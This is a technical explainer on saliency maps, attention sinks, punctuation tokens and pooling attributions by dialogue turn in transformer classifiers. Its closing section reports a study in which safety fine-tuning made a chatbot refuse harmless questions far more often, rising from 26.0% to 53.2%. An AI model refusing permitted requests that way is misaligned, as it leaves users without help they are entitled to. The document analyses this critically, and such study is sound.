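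Sometimes the task requires excluding special tokens. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) select the highest-scoring part of a text and train a second classifier on that part alone. They exclude special tokens when they select by attention scores. Keeping 20% of the refund conversation would mean keeping about four tokens. If those were [CLS], both [SEP]s and a full stop, the second classifier would have no words to work with.

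Leaving out special tokens is riskier when the map is supposed to explain the original classifier. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, objects to doing this in studies of attention, because conclusions drawn from the words alone may be wrong if the model really uses its attention to special tokens. The same objection applies to gradients, although [CLS] is the same in every input, which is a fair reason to leave it out when the question is why two conversations got different labels.

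Dropping a special token before scaling makes the words look brighter, as in the earlier worked example. It can also hide a difference between two conversations. Suppose that words hold 60% of the gradient norm in one conversation, with 12% at "never", and only 15% in another, with 3% at "never". After hiding everything else and rescaling the words to 100%, "never" gets 20% in both. The two maps can look identical, even though in the second conversation the classifier's output is mostly sensitive to tokens that the map no longer shows.

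Rescaling also makes the numbers wrong when signed scores add up to a known total. For example, integrated gradients might divide a logit difference of 3.0 into 1.8 for the words and 1.2 for the special tokens. Rescaling the word scores to total 3.0 would multiply each by 5/3 and attribute to them an effect that the method assigned to the special tokens. A program can avoid this by leaving the word scores unchanged and printing the hidden tokens' 1.2 next to the map.

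## What separators, punctuation and first tokens do inside the model

Suppose the map of the refund conversation is brightest at the last [SEP]. The model may use that separator as an attention sink, a token that receives a head's attention when no other token is relevant to that head. Its brightness may then have nothing to do with the complaint. Or the model may use the separator as an aggregation position, which collects information from the words, including the complaint, and holds it for later layers to use in predicting the label.

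Either role can produce a large gradient at the token's embedding. A sink gets its gradient through the high attention weights, as the rule for value vectors showed. An aggregation position gets it through the residual connection. Suppose the hidden state at the full stop after "came" is the full stop's own embedding plus half of the embedding of "never", and the logit is $w \cdot h$:

$$h = e_{\text{stop}} + 0.5\, e_{\text{never}}, \qquad \nabla_{e_{\text{stop}}} s = w, \qquad \nabla_{e_{\text{never}}} s = 0.5\, w$$

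The full stop is twice as bright as "never" in the saliency map, although it would be the same token if the customer had written "finally" instead of "never". Telling the roles apart requires evidence from inside the model.

### Separators as sinks in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* provides the classic evidence for the sink role. It ran the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received more than half of the attention. It occurs twice in a segment, so an even spread would give it about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers attended more to [CLS], and heads in the last layers attended more to full stops and commas.

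The paper suggests that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" for when a head's function doesn't apply. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. For example, at the direct object of a verb, one head in layer 8 attends to the verb, and it picks the right word 87% of the time. At words that are not nouns, it mostly attends to [SEP]. The paper also considered whether [SEP] gathers a summary of the segment. If it did, the [SEP] positions should attend broadly to the words, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

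As a further check, the paper computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. The gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to [SEP] becomes high.

A saliency map uses the gradient with respect to token vectors, not attention weights. If $g$ is the gradient at a head's output, the gradient on the attention weight $\alpha_j$ is $g \cdot v_j$, which shrinks with the value vector $v_j$, while the gradient on $v_j$ is still $\alpha_j\, g$. Suppose [SEP] has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.01, and $g$ has length 1. The gradient on the attention weight is then at most 0.01, while the gradient on the value vector has length 0.6. So small gradients on the attention weights of separators do not imply that separators will be dark in a saliency map, and a bright separator does not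 contradict that finding.

The finding is also limited because the derivative changes one attention weight and holds the others fixed. Softmax weights sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. If a head moved 0.3 of its attention from [SEP] to "refund", its output would change by $0.3\,(v_{\text{refund}} - v_{\text{[SEP]}})$, which could be large. Attention to [SEP] can therefore matter even if [SEP] contributes almost nothing itself, because that attention could have gone to a word.

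In the last layer, attention from [CLS] was about as spread out as an even distribution over 49 tokens. This suggests that [CLS] was collecting information from the whole segment, as its role in BERT's original training would require. [CLS] and [SEP] therefore had different roles in the same model, at least on Wikipedia paragraphs and before fine-tuning. A classifier trained on dialogues with a separator after every turn might use [SEP] differently.

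### How sinks form in decoders

In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies and find sinks in nearly every kind of transformer, including those that process images. They stress that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink, so a plot of the attention weights can't identify one.

In decoders, the first token is usually the attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that this sink appears during pretraining, once a model has trained effectively on enough data. It appears even in small models and when the input is random tokens. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the attention weights to add up to 1, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. This fits the idea that sinks absorb attention that softmax forces a head to assign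 somewhere.

They also found that the first token's hidden state in LLaMA3-8B has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, while its key and value vectors have much smaller norms. Attention heads attend to this token because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because its value vector is small, the token adds little to the heads' output.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how the model builds this sink. Because of the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later position gets a mixture of several vectors, which partly cancel. If the value vectors all have length 1 and an average similarity of $a^2$, the expected squared length of the mixture is

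$$a^2 + (1 - a^2) \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights. With $a^2 = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, this is 0.55. At the first position it is always 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers respond to this difference by adding a very large vector at the first position, and it points in the same direction whatever the text.

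To check that the mechanism depends on position, Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence token, so that each text started with an ordinary word. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads in which the first position was a strong sink fell from 94% to 89% across all layers, but stayed at 95% from the third layer up. The hidden states at the first position still converged on one direction across 1,024 texts. In Mistral-7B, however, removing the token cut the share from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to Mistral's training, in which each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens and the first token often fell outside it.

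The Llama result extends the earlier point about identical opening tokens to different ones. The state at the first position soon points in the same direction whether a conversation starts with "Customer" or "Hello", so it can't contain much about the conversation or even its first word.

#### Sinks at other positions

Later tokens can become sinks too. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was blocked from attending to anything before it. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form in the middle layers, where certain feed-forward networks turn a token's vector towards the direction of the main sink. The length of the resulting vector determines how much attention the token gets and for how many layers. The first token's sink weakens in the same layers. According to *Attention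 Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), punctuation can also become a local sink. A full stop in a chat log could therefore be a sink in only some layers of a model.

Some newer models have a built-in alternative to the first-token sink, such as a learned parameter that takes up spare attention or a gate that can shut off a head's output. These don't always remove the sink. The first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has the learned parameter. But gates seem to reduce the effect on gradients. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a standard model with a gated one during training. The first token's value vectors developed very large gradients in the standard model's middle and late layers, where the sink also formed, but their gradients stayed much smaller in the gated model. Although these are gradients of the training loss, they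 suggest that the first token's brightness in a saliency map may depend partly on the attention design.

A hidden state with a large norm isn't a reliable sign of a sink either. Chen and colleagues trained models while weakening the gradients that reach the value vectors of sink tokens. The sinks remained, but the hidden states with extremely large norms mostly disappeared.

### Whether sinks affect the output

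A sink might be useful because of what it prevents. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that deep models risk mixing their tokens' information until the hidden states become too similar to tell apart, and that sinks slow this down. They start from the derivative of one position's final hidden state with respect to another position's input, and prove an upper bound on its size:

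$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)} \bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

A route is a sequence of positions from $i$ to $j$, one per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step, combined over heads, with an extra term for staying in place through the residual connection. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a sink receives 80% of the attention everywhere, 20% is left for the words, so routes with two attention steps between words have a combined weight of at most $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ in a single head.

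Backpropagation multiplies the same derivatives to produce a saliency map. Sinks may therefore partly explain why a real model mixes less than the toy network with even attention, and why a readout position can keep a large part of its own gradient. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't predict how bright any token will be.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the hidden states at other positions changed. The change stayed fairly contained when the prompt included the beginning-of-sequence token, but spread much further without it. They also predicted that larger models should have stronger sinks, and found strong sinks in 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

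Removing a token that was present throughout training could disturb a model for other reasons. The effect also isn't uniform. When Peng and colleagues removed the token from Mistral-7B, the sink vanished and the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. But their texts had at most 64 tokens, and Barbero and colleagues expect sinks to matter most in long contexts.

#### Setting the sink's value vector to zero

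The attention sink at the first token affects Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, even though its value vector is already short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiplied that vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, rose steadily as the factor approached 0. If the sink were only a place to put spare attention, shrinking the vector should have made little difference.

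Their explanation is that the sink's value vector points partly against those of the other tokens. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 between the sink and the others, but about 0.2 among the others. When a head spreads small amounts of attention over many irrelevant words, their value vectors add up in a shared direction, and the sink cancels some of the sum. They approximate the length of a head's output by

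$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \|v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2 \kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention on the sink, $v_1$ is its value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with $v_1$. Take $\|v_1\| = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$ and a cosine similarity of −0.2, so that $\gamma = -0.1$. With all its attention on the sink, the head has an output of length 0.5. With 76% on the sink, the length is only 0.41, because the remaining words and the sink partly cancel.

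Cunningham and Muça Cirone reasonably call this active suppression of information, but the sink need not hold information about the text. A vector that is nearly the same for every input works like a constant added by the network. The rest of the network was trained with that constant present, so deleting it does damage, just as deleting a bias term would. A first token can therefore be necessary for good predictions without helping to explain why two conversations got different labels.

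### Separators that tag other tokens

A constant vector at the first position reaches every later token, but one at a separator in the middle of a text reaches only the tokens after the separator, at least in a decoder, and this can be informative. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks "catch, tag, and release" tokens. A group of tokens attends to the sink, attention adds the same vector to each of them, and later layers can use that vector to identify the group.

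They demonstrate this on a small two-layer decoder that averages the numbers after a [SEP]. Each number $x$ enters as the vector $(x, -1)$, and [SEP] enters as $(0, -s)$ with a large $s$, say 10, where the second component is the tag. In the first layer, every number after [SEP] has a match score of 10 with it, and much lower scores with the other numbers if these are small. The later numbers therefore attend almost entirely to [SEP], and the layer adds about 10 to their tags, which become about 9. The numbers before [SEP] can't attend to it, and their tags become 0, as does the tag of [SEP] itself. The second layer attends evenly to the tokens with a large tag, ignores the rest, and outputs the average.

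[SEP] is a typical attention sink in this example, since it attracts nearly all the later attention and contributes nothing to the number component. The answer still depends on its position, which determines which numbers get the tag. The example proves that a network with suitable weights can work this way, but not that trained models do.

The evidence from trained models is suggestive. In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. Its outputs formed two groups, depending on which sink each token had attended to, and the groups were still visible in layer 17. They also compared ways of compressing the model to half its size. Two common methods removed some of the sinks, and the resulting models benefited less from worked examples in the prompt than a model compressed in a way that preserved the sinks. But compression changes many other things in a model, so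 the lost sinks may not be the cause.

In dialogue, a decoder could use the [SEP] after "came." to tag all the agent's words, which would let later layers keep the apology apart from the complaint. High saliency on the separator would then reflect the division between the turns, even though the separator held no summary of either.

### Punctuation and label words that gather information

A token aggregates context only if its hidden state depends on the surrounding words and the model later uses that dependence. Work on BERT by Mohebbi and colleagues provides evidence on the first condition. When their small models estimated sentence length, accuracy fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last, because most tokens' hidden states lose information about position as the layers mix them. In the upper layers, the hidden states of [SEP] and the full stop still varied visibly with position,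 while those of "the" and "and" did not. This helps explain why [SEP] and the full stop scored highest in those layers.

The two accounts of [SEP] are compatible. A separator that attends mostly to itself in the middle layers mixes in little from the words, so it may keep its position information better than they do. That information was already in its embedding, and later layers can use it to work out how long the text is but not what the customer wrote.

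Their experiment with swapped clauses comes closer to showing that a token gathers information from the words around it. They took sentences such as "the glass broke and i cut myself" and reversed the clauses, which leaves the grammar intact but puts the events in an odd order. The hidden states of "and" and "but" changed noticeably in the upper layers, while those of other words hardly changed. The same two words also had some of the highest gradient scores when a small model had to detect the reversed sentences. The hidden state at "and" evidently contains something about how the clauses fit together, since the small model could use it. Finding out whether BERT also uses it would require changing the hidden state and observing the effect.

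#### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran such tests on decoders. Each prompt in one set described a person who loves parties and a person who hates them, both invited to a gala, and ended with "John feels very". They measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. In Pythia-2.8b, several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties," and less to the words in the phrase.

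They then used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They took value vectors from a prompt with the opposite preferences and inserted them at chosen positions. They also froze the attention weights so that attention could not shift away from the altered commas.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
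| The words before the comma only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas thus accounted for about half of the effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. When Tigges and colleagues ended the phrases with full stops, adding 22 tokens of irrelevant text after them raised the effect of the full stops from 0.29 to 1.15 times that of the preceding words. A complaint near the start of a long conversation might likewise affect the label mainly through punctuation, but the evidence comes from one kind of artificial prompt.

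They also tested natural film reviews, using only those with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. They had identified a direction in the model's vector space that separates positive from negative sentiment. Removing that direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop. Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy by less than 1%. Replacing each comma's vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points. This last test is particularly relevant to sinks because the average keeps what all commas share and removes only what varies with the text.

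Nouns can play the same role. In template reviews that end with "This movie is", GPT-2 collects sentiment information at the final "movie" and reads it from that position. It also attends directly to words like "horrible".

#### Other models and other punctuation

The role of punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the vectors of chosen tokens to zero while a model answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, punctuation was sufficient, because performance stayed high when almost every vector except those at full stops and question marks was zero. It was also necessary, because performance collapsed when only those vectors were zero. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them.

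*LLM-Microscope* (2025) instead deleted punctuation and common function words from the text, and found consistently worse performance on knowledge and long-context tests. The paper takes this as evidence that models store context in such tokens. This is weaker evidence than patching, because deleting commas also makes a text harder to parse.

#### Label words in prompts

A developer can also classify dialogues by giving a decoder a few labelled examples before the new conversation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied where the information from such examples goes. To trace it, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and summed the results over heads:

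$$I(i, j) = \left| \sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ij} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} \right|$$

In a single head, the attention weight times its gradient equals $\alpha_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$. This is also gradient times input for the value vector $v_j$ along the path from position $j$ to position $i$. An attention sink with a short value vector therefore scores low even if its attention weight is high.

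In GPT2-XL, information in the early layers flowed most strongly from the text of the examples to their label words, such as "Positive". In the later layers, it flowed most strongly from the label words to the final token, where the model produces its answer. To test this, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text. Doing so in the first five layers changed many of the model's predictions. Doing so in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating other words chosen at random. They also replaced the examples with stored hidden states from the label words, and performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that those states hold much of the information in the examples.

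A gradient map of such a prompt may therefore be bright at the label words of the examples. This brightness could reflect the meaning of the label, information the model has gathered there from the example text, or both.

In chat models, the role-marker tokens after the user's message can likewise carry gathered information that the model uses in later decisions.

### Telling a sink from a summary

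The table lists the results expected from the definitions for a separator in a decoder. Results for real tokens may fall between those in the columns, and a token's role can change from one layer to the next.

| Test | Sink | Sink that tags tokens | Aggregation position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the words but not the length | Hidden state barely changes | Hidden state barely changes | Hidden state changes |
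| Copy in its hidden state from another conversation | Output barely changes | Output barely changes | Output moves towards the other conversation's |
| Set its value vector to zero | Model may get worse | Model may get worse | Model may get worse |
| Move the separator | Output changes little | Different tokens get the tag | It gathers different text |

The easiest test is to change the words. A developer could run the refund conversation with "never" and then with "finally", and compare the hidden states at the last [SEP] layer by layer. The two versions should have the same number of tokens, because a separator can encode its position, as it does in BERT. The similarity also needs a baseline, because hidden states in large models tend to point in broadly similar directions, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 may be unremarkable. For this reason, Peng and colleagues compared the first position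 with later ones over many texts. They left out the beginning-of-sequence token because it is the same in every text, which would have made the similarity trivial.

A hidden state that changes may still have no effect on the label, so the next step is patching. Let $z$ be the difference between the two escalation logits. Suppose $z$ is 3 with "never" and −1 with "finally". The developer runs the "finally" version again, but replaces the hidden state at the last [SEP] in layer 6 with the one from the "never" version. If $z$ rises to 1, the patch has restored half of the difference:

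$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{finally}}}{z_{\text{never}} - z_{\text{finally}}} = \frac{1 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.5$$

Patching distinguishes the roles better than setting a vector to zero. The state at a first-token sink is nearly the same in both conversations, so patching it has almost no effect, although setting it to zero can damage every prediction. The effect of patching also depends on the layer. At the embeddings, patching [SEP] changes nothing because both conversations start with the same vector. In the last layer of a BERT classifier, patching [CLS] restores the whole difference because the classifier uses only that vector.

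A patch with no effect doesn't rule out aggregation. The model may hold the same information at "came", the full stop and [SEP], so the others can still supply it when one is patched. Patching several positions together can reveal this redundancy. If the attention weights aren't frozen, the model may also attend less to the patched position, as Tigges and colleagues anticipated.

Comparing attention with value vectors requires only one run. If [SEP] has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.01, while "never" has 0.1 and 1, the products are 0.006 and 0.1, and the apparent importance reverses. But length alone misses direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculate a token's contribution to a head's output as

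$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\, \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ now includes the head's output matrix. The contributions to an output add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token opposes the result. For tokens after the first in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight times relative length explained 58% of the variation in these contributions, and attention weight times direction explained 83%. A small contribution is good evidence of a sink in that head. A large one doesn't establish aggregation, because a tag can be a large contribution too.

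A separator that tags a turn adds the same vector in similar conversations, so patching between them or comparing their hidden states won't reveal the tag. Moving the separator is more informative. The developer could move the first [SEP] from after "came." to after "Sorry," and check the hidden states of the agent's words. If "Agent" and "Sorry" lose a component that the rest of those words keep, the separator was probably tagging the turn.

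## From token scores to speakers and turns

A map of a long conversation can hold several hundred token scores, but a developer reviewing an escalation usually wants to know which turn or speaker led to it. The simplest approach is to sum the scores in each turn. The result depends on how the program combines the scores and where it counts the speaker labels. A turn can also get a high total just because it repeats something from an earlier turn.

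### Labels that depend on several turns

A customer's "No." supports escalation after "Has the refund arrived?" and ends the conversation after "Is there anything else?" The reply is the same in both cases, so the classifier has to combine it with the agent's question.

Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, measured how much context matters for recognising dialogue acts, which are labels such as "yes-answer" or "statement" that describe what a stretch of speech does in a conversation. They trained XLNet, a transformer that can process long texts in successive windows, on telephone conversations with 42 such labels. Given one turn at a time, the model misclassified all 73 yes-answers in the test set, mostly as the "uh-huh" that shows someone is listening. Given the surrounding turns too, it misclassified 17.8% of them. Adding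 context also reduced the number of labels the model never recognised correctly from 24 to four.

In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) give an example of the same effect within one model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict when a speaker is about to finish. Given only the word "tomorrow", the model assigned a very low probability to the end of the turn. The probability was much higher when the previous speaker had asked "when will you meet again".

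A saliency map scores the question and the reply separately, so the scores don't show whether the label depends on the combination of the two. If the reply "No" has a high score and the question has a low one, the label may still depend on the question. The developer can check by keeping the reply, changing the question and rerunning the classifier.

Punctuation can also be real evidence in dialogue. In the recorded meetings that Żelasko and colleagues used as a second test, 1,231 of the 1,241 questions ended in a question mark. The model got 8.9% of those questions wrong, compared with 60.8% of the 51 statements that ended in a question mark. When they trained the model on text without punctuation or capitals, the share of segments with wrong boundaries rose from 8.4% to 17.5% on the telephone conversations. A saliency map that highlights a question mark may therefore be reasonable for this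 task, though the comparison shows only that the cue is useful, not how any particular map would look.

### Pooling scores by turn

Suppose one turn has twenty tokens that each score 0.05, and another has two tokens that each score 0.3. Four reasonable ways of pooling give these results:

| Method | Long turn | Short turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.30 |
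| Length of the joined gradients | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The sum is larger for the long turn, and the other three scores are larger for the short one. For integrated gradients, the sum is the natural choice because it gives the turn's share of the change in the logit. The sum of gradient norms has no such meaning. The last row combines these norms as for the pieces of a split word, which gives $\sqrt{20 \times 0.05^2}$ for the long turn and $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3^2}$ for the short one.

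The mean is also biased, because low-scoring tokens pull it down. If the short turn gained ten tokens of small talk that each scored zero, its mean would fall from 0.30 to 0.05, the same as the long turn's, while its sum would stay at 0.60. For sums of unsigned scores, comparing a turn's share of the total score with its share of the tokens helps correct for length. Before that addition, the long turn has 62.5% of the total score but 91% of the tokens, so its mean score per token is below the overall mean.

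The maximum is sensitive to a single high-scoring token, which may be a separator. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) reduces this risk by scoring whole sentences and giving each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Its scores come mostly from attention weights, which also tend to concentrate on punctuation. In a trial on ten conversations from each of two data sets, scoring sentences instead of words clearly improved the scorer that averages attention weights, but another attention-based scorer did better with words.

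#### Positive and negative scores

Signed scores can cancel within a turn. If "never" contributes 0.8 to the escalation logit and "thanks" contributes −0.7, the turn's total is 0.1, the same total a turn of small talk could have. Printing the positive and negative sums separately distinguishes the two turns.

Norms don't cancel when summed, but they don't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. *Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) rejects the L2 norm for this reason when pooling scores over dialogue turns. A third option is to drop the negative scores, as *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) does when it ranks the user turns that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. If negative scores are dropped token by token, the turn in the example scores 0.8 and ranks above one whose only score is 0.5, although its net contribution is much smaller.

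Cancellation also affects averages over many conversations. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Interpretation of Tagging*, built a tool for slot filling, the task of marking words such as "Paris" as a destination in a booking request. Every token gets its own label, so one request produces many maps. The tool pools the scores by type of word, and for each layer it computes

$$\bar{A}_{P,L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{P,j}$$

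where $a_{P,j}$ is the score of token $j$ for the predicted label $P$, and the sum covers all $n$ tokens whose true label is $L$. An average near zero could mean that these tokens rarely matter, or that they often matter in opposite directions. The tool can also plot the individual scores, which would distinguish the two cases.

#### Where to count speaker labels

In the refund conversation, suppose the customer's words score 0.6 in total and the agent's score 0.7, while their speaker labels score 0.5 and 0.1. The customer's turn leads by 1.1 to 0.8 if the labels count as part of the turns, but the agent's turn leads if they don't. Giving each label its own row avoids the choice. Whether to count the labels matters most when turns are short. In "Customer: No. [SEP]", only one of the five tokens is a word the customer said.

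Grouping a speaker label with the words it introduces makes sense for scores at the input embeddings, since the label tells the classifier who said them, but it may be wrong for scores at hidden states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) inserted concepts into a language model's hidden states and used gradients to find which positions affected its answers. Role markers such as "user" and "model" had strong scores in the middle and late layers. In a decoder, a marker at the start of a turn can attend only to what came before it, so its hidden state may hold information about earlier turns but can't hold any about the words that follow.

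### The current turn and its context

Pooled scores can be used to estimate how much a classifier relies on the turn it is labelling and how much on the conversation before it. The BERT classifier in Wang's *Opening the Black Box* (2024) was suitable for this because its input was each student utterance together with the one before it. It labelled student "talk moves", the kinds of contribution that students make to class discussion. The data set had 567 transcripts of mathematics lessons with 59,874 student utterances, and the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.78 and an F1 score of 0.67 over five labels.

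Wang compared integrated gradients, gradient times input and a score called "saliency", which is the signed sum of a gradient's components. At BERT's raw embeddings, that sum would be only rounding error. Wang deleted up to five tokens from utterances the classifier had labelled correctly, starting with the highest-scoring. Accuracy fell faster than with random deletions for all three methods, and fastest for integrated gradients. Deletion creates unnatural inputs, so this is only rough evidence that the scores are faithful. Wang also excluded utterances shorter than ten tokens, which probably removed many of the replies that depend most on the previous speaker, and did not report how the scores divided between the two utterances.

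Ekstedt and Skantze pooled token scores by turn. They computed integrated gradients at two points in each of 500 sampled dialogues, for a total of 1,000 maps. Each point was a real change of speaker to which the model had given a probability above 0.2. For the baseline, they replaced the words with an "unknown word" token, because it worked better than zero vectors, and kept the speaker tokens fixed. The speaker tokens therefore got no score, however much the model relied on them.

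The current turn mostly raised the probability that the speaker was about to finish, while the four turns before it tended to lower that probability. Ekstedt and Skantze suggest that earlier turns can show that a grammatically complete sentence is not yet a complete reply, and say that this needs further study. These maps can't settle the question because they cover only places where the speaker did stop, where lowering the probability makes the prediction worse. The earlier turns could still help overall if they lowered the probability even more where the speaker carried on. It seems likely that they help to some extent, since the model's accuracy dropped most when Ekstedt and Skantze removed all of them.

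The average also hides exceptions such as "tomorrow", where the earlier question made the end of the turn more likely. About 70% of the attention to the last five turns went to the current one. The other 30% went to turns that mostly counted against the prediction, but attention weights couldn't show this because they have no sign.

#### Scores relative to other turns

Molnar and colleagues studied how the first nine utterances in a ten-utterance excerpt affected a language model's prediction of the tenth. They used 8,705 excerpts from telephone conversations and 2,395 from a task in which one person guides another along a route on a map. The models were GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT, before and after fine-tuning on these dialogues. They computed attribution scores with DeepLift, a method related to integrated gradients that compares the network's activations on the real input with those on a baseline.

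They added up the signed scores for each utterance and, separately, for each speaker label. To compare models, they then rescaled each total $\Phi_i$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\Phi_i}{\max_k |\Phi_k|} - \text{mean}_j\left(\frac{\Phi_j}{\max_k |\Phi_k|}\right)$$

This makes every score relative to the rest of the excerpt. If three utterances have totals of −1, −3 and −5, dividing by 5 gives −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0, and subtracting the mean gives 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The first utterance gets a positive score even though it made the prediction less likely, because it lowered the prediction less than the other two did.

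After fine-tuning on the telephone conversations, the models gave more weight to nearby utterances, especially the other speaker's. The route task showed no clear trend. In both datasets, the scores of the speaker labels became more even across the excerpt. Molnar and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models had learned to use the labels consistently as markers of turn-taking. This is plausible because a speaker label is as informative in the first turn as in the ninth. But relative scores can't show whether the labels came to matter more, because equally unimportant labels would also have even scores.

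They also found that repetition had mixed effects. In GPT-2 on the telephone conversations, an utterance scored higher when it shared whole phrases with the target and lower when it shared only words. Since they summed the scores, utterance length could have affected these results too. The telephone utterances averaged 14.6 words, with a standard deviation of 19.

### Labels for a speaker

Some classifiers label a person, and the evidence can then be spread over everything that person said. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, recruited 460 people to play Mafia by text chat, and analysed 44 games. A few players in each game are secretly mafiosi, who try to eliminate the others, and the rest are bystanders, who try to work out who the mafiosi are. Three models then had to identify the mafiosi from the players' messages:

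| Model | Accuracy | F1 for mafiosi |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| BERT on the player's own messages | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| BERT on each message with the earlier conversation | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 on each message with the earlier conversation | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The models had to name ten mafiosi among the 39 players who spoke in the five test games, so an F1 score of 0.50 means they found five. Their accuracy was 0.74, the same as if they had called everyone a bystander. The models were more useful for ranking players by suspicion, which is what a bystander needs when voting.

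To see what GPT-2 had learned, Ibraheem and colleagues had it write messages as a mafioso and as a bystander, without using gradients. They picked out four features of these messages and counted them by hand in five of the training games. Mafiosi referred to other players 2.00 times on average, compared with 1.06 for bystanders. They discussed eliminating a particular player 1.30 times, compared with 0.65, and asked whom to eliminate 0.40 times, compared with 0.10. Only bystanders expressed confusion.

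These counts, like summed saliency scores, depend on how much each player talked. Over all 44 games, mafiosi sent about 8.9 messages each and bystanders about 4.2, so the first two differences could mostly reflect this gap. A saliency map pooled by speaker would also need to be corrected for how much each speaker said.

In one test game, GPT-2 gave its highest probability of being a mafioso, 0.98, to a bystander who often mentioned and accused others. A gradient map of that prediction might well have highlighted the other players' names, but that wouldn't show whether the model was responding to accusations or to any mention of a player. The feature counts helped because they counted mentions and accusations separately.

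### Safety judgements

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, used pooling to study a chatbot's decision to answer or refuse. They wrote 600 requests that each combine a background sentence with a question. Either part can sound dangerous while the other is harmless. They computed gradient times input for the first six tokens of the reply and pooled the scores over the two sentences.

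Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They had fine-tuned one version on examples that reason about the consequences of answering. Only this version had clearly higher positive scores for the question than for the background. All four versions received the same requests, so sentence length can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues consider this difference one of the main reasons their training works.

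The model's behaviour supports this only in part. On requests where the two parts disagreed, the new training reduced harmful answers from 60.6% to 16.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions from 26.0% to 53.2%. If the model's answers depended on a question's consequences, it should have refused fewer harmless questions. The higher scores show that its first words were more sensitive to the question, which could include sensitivity to alarming words in it. Wu and colleagues say their analysis is limited to surface-level correlations.

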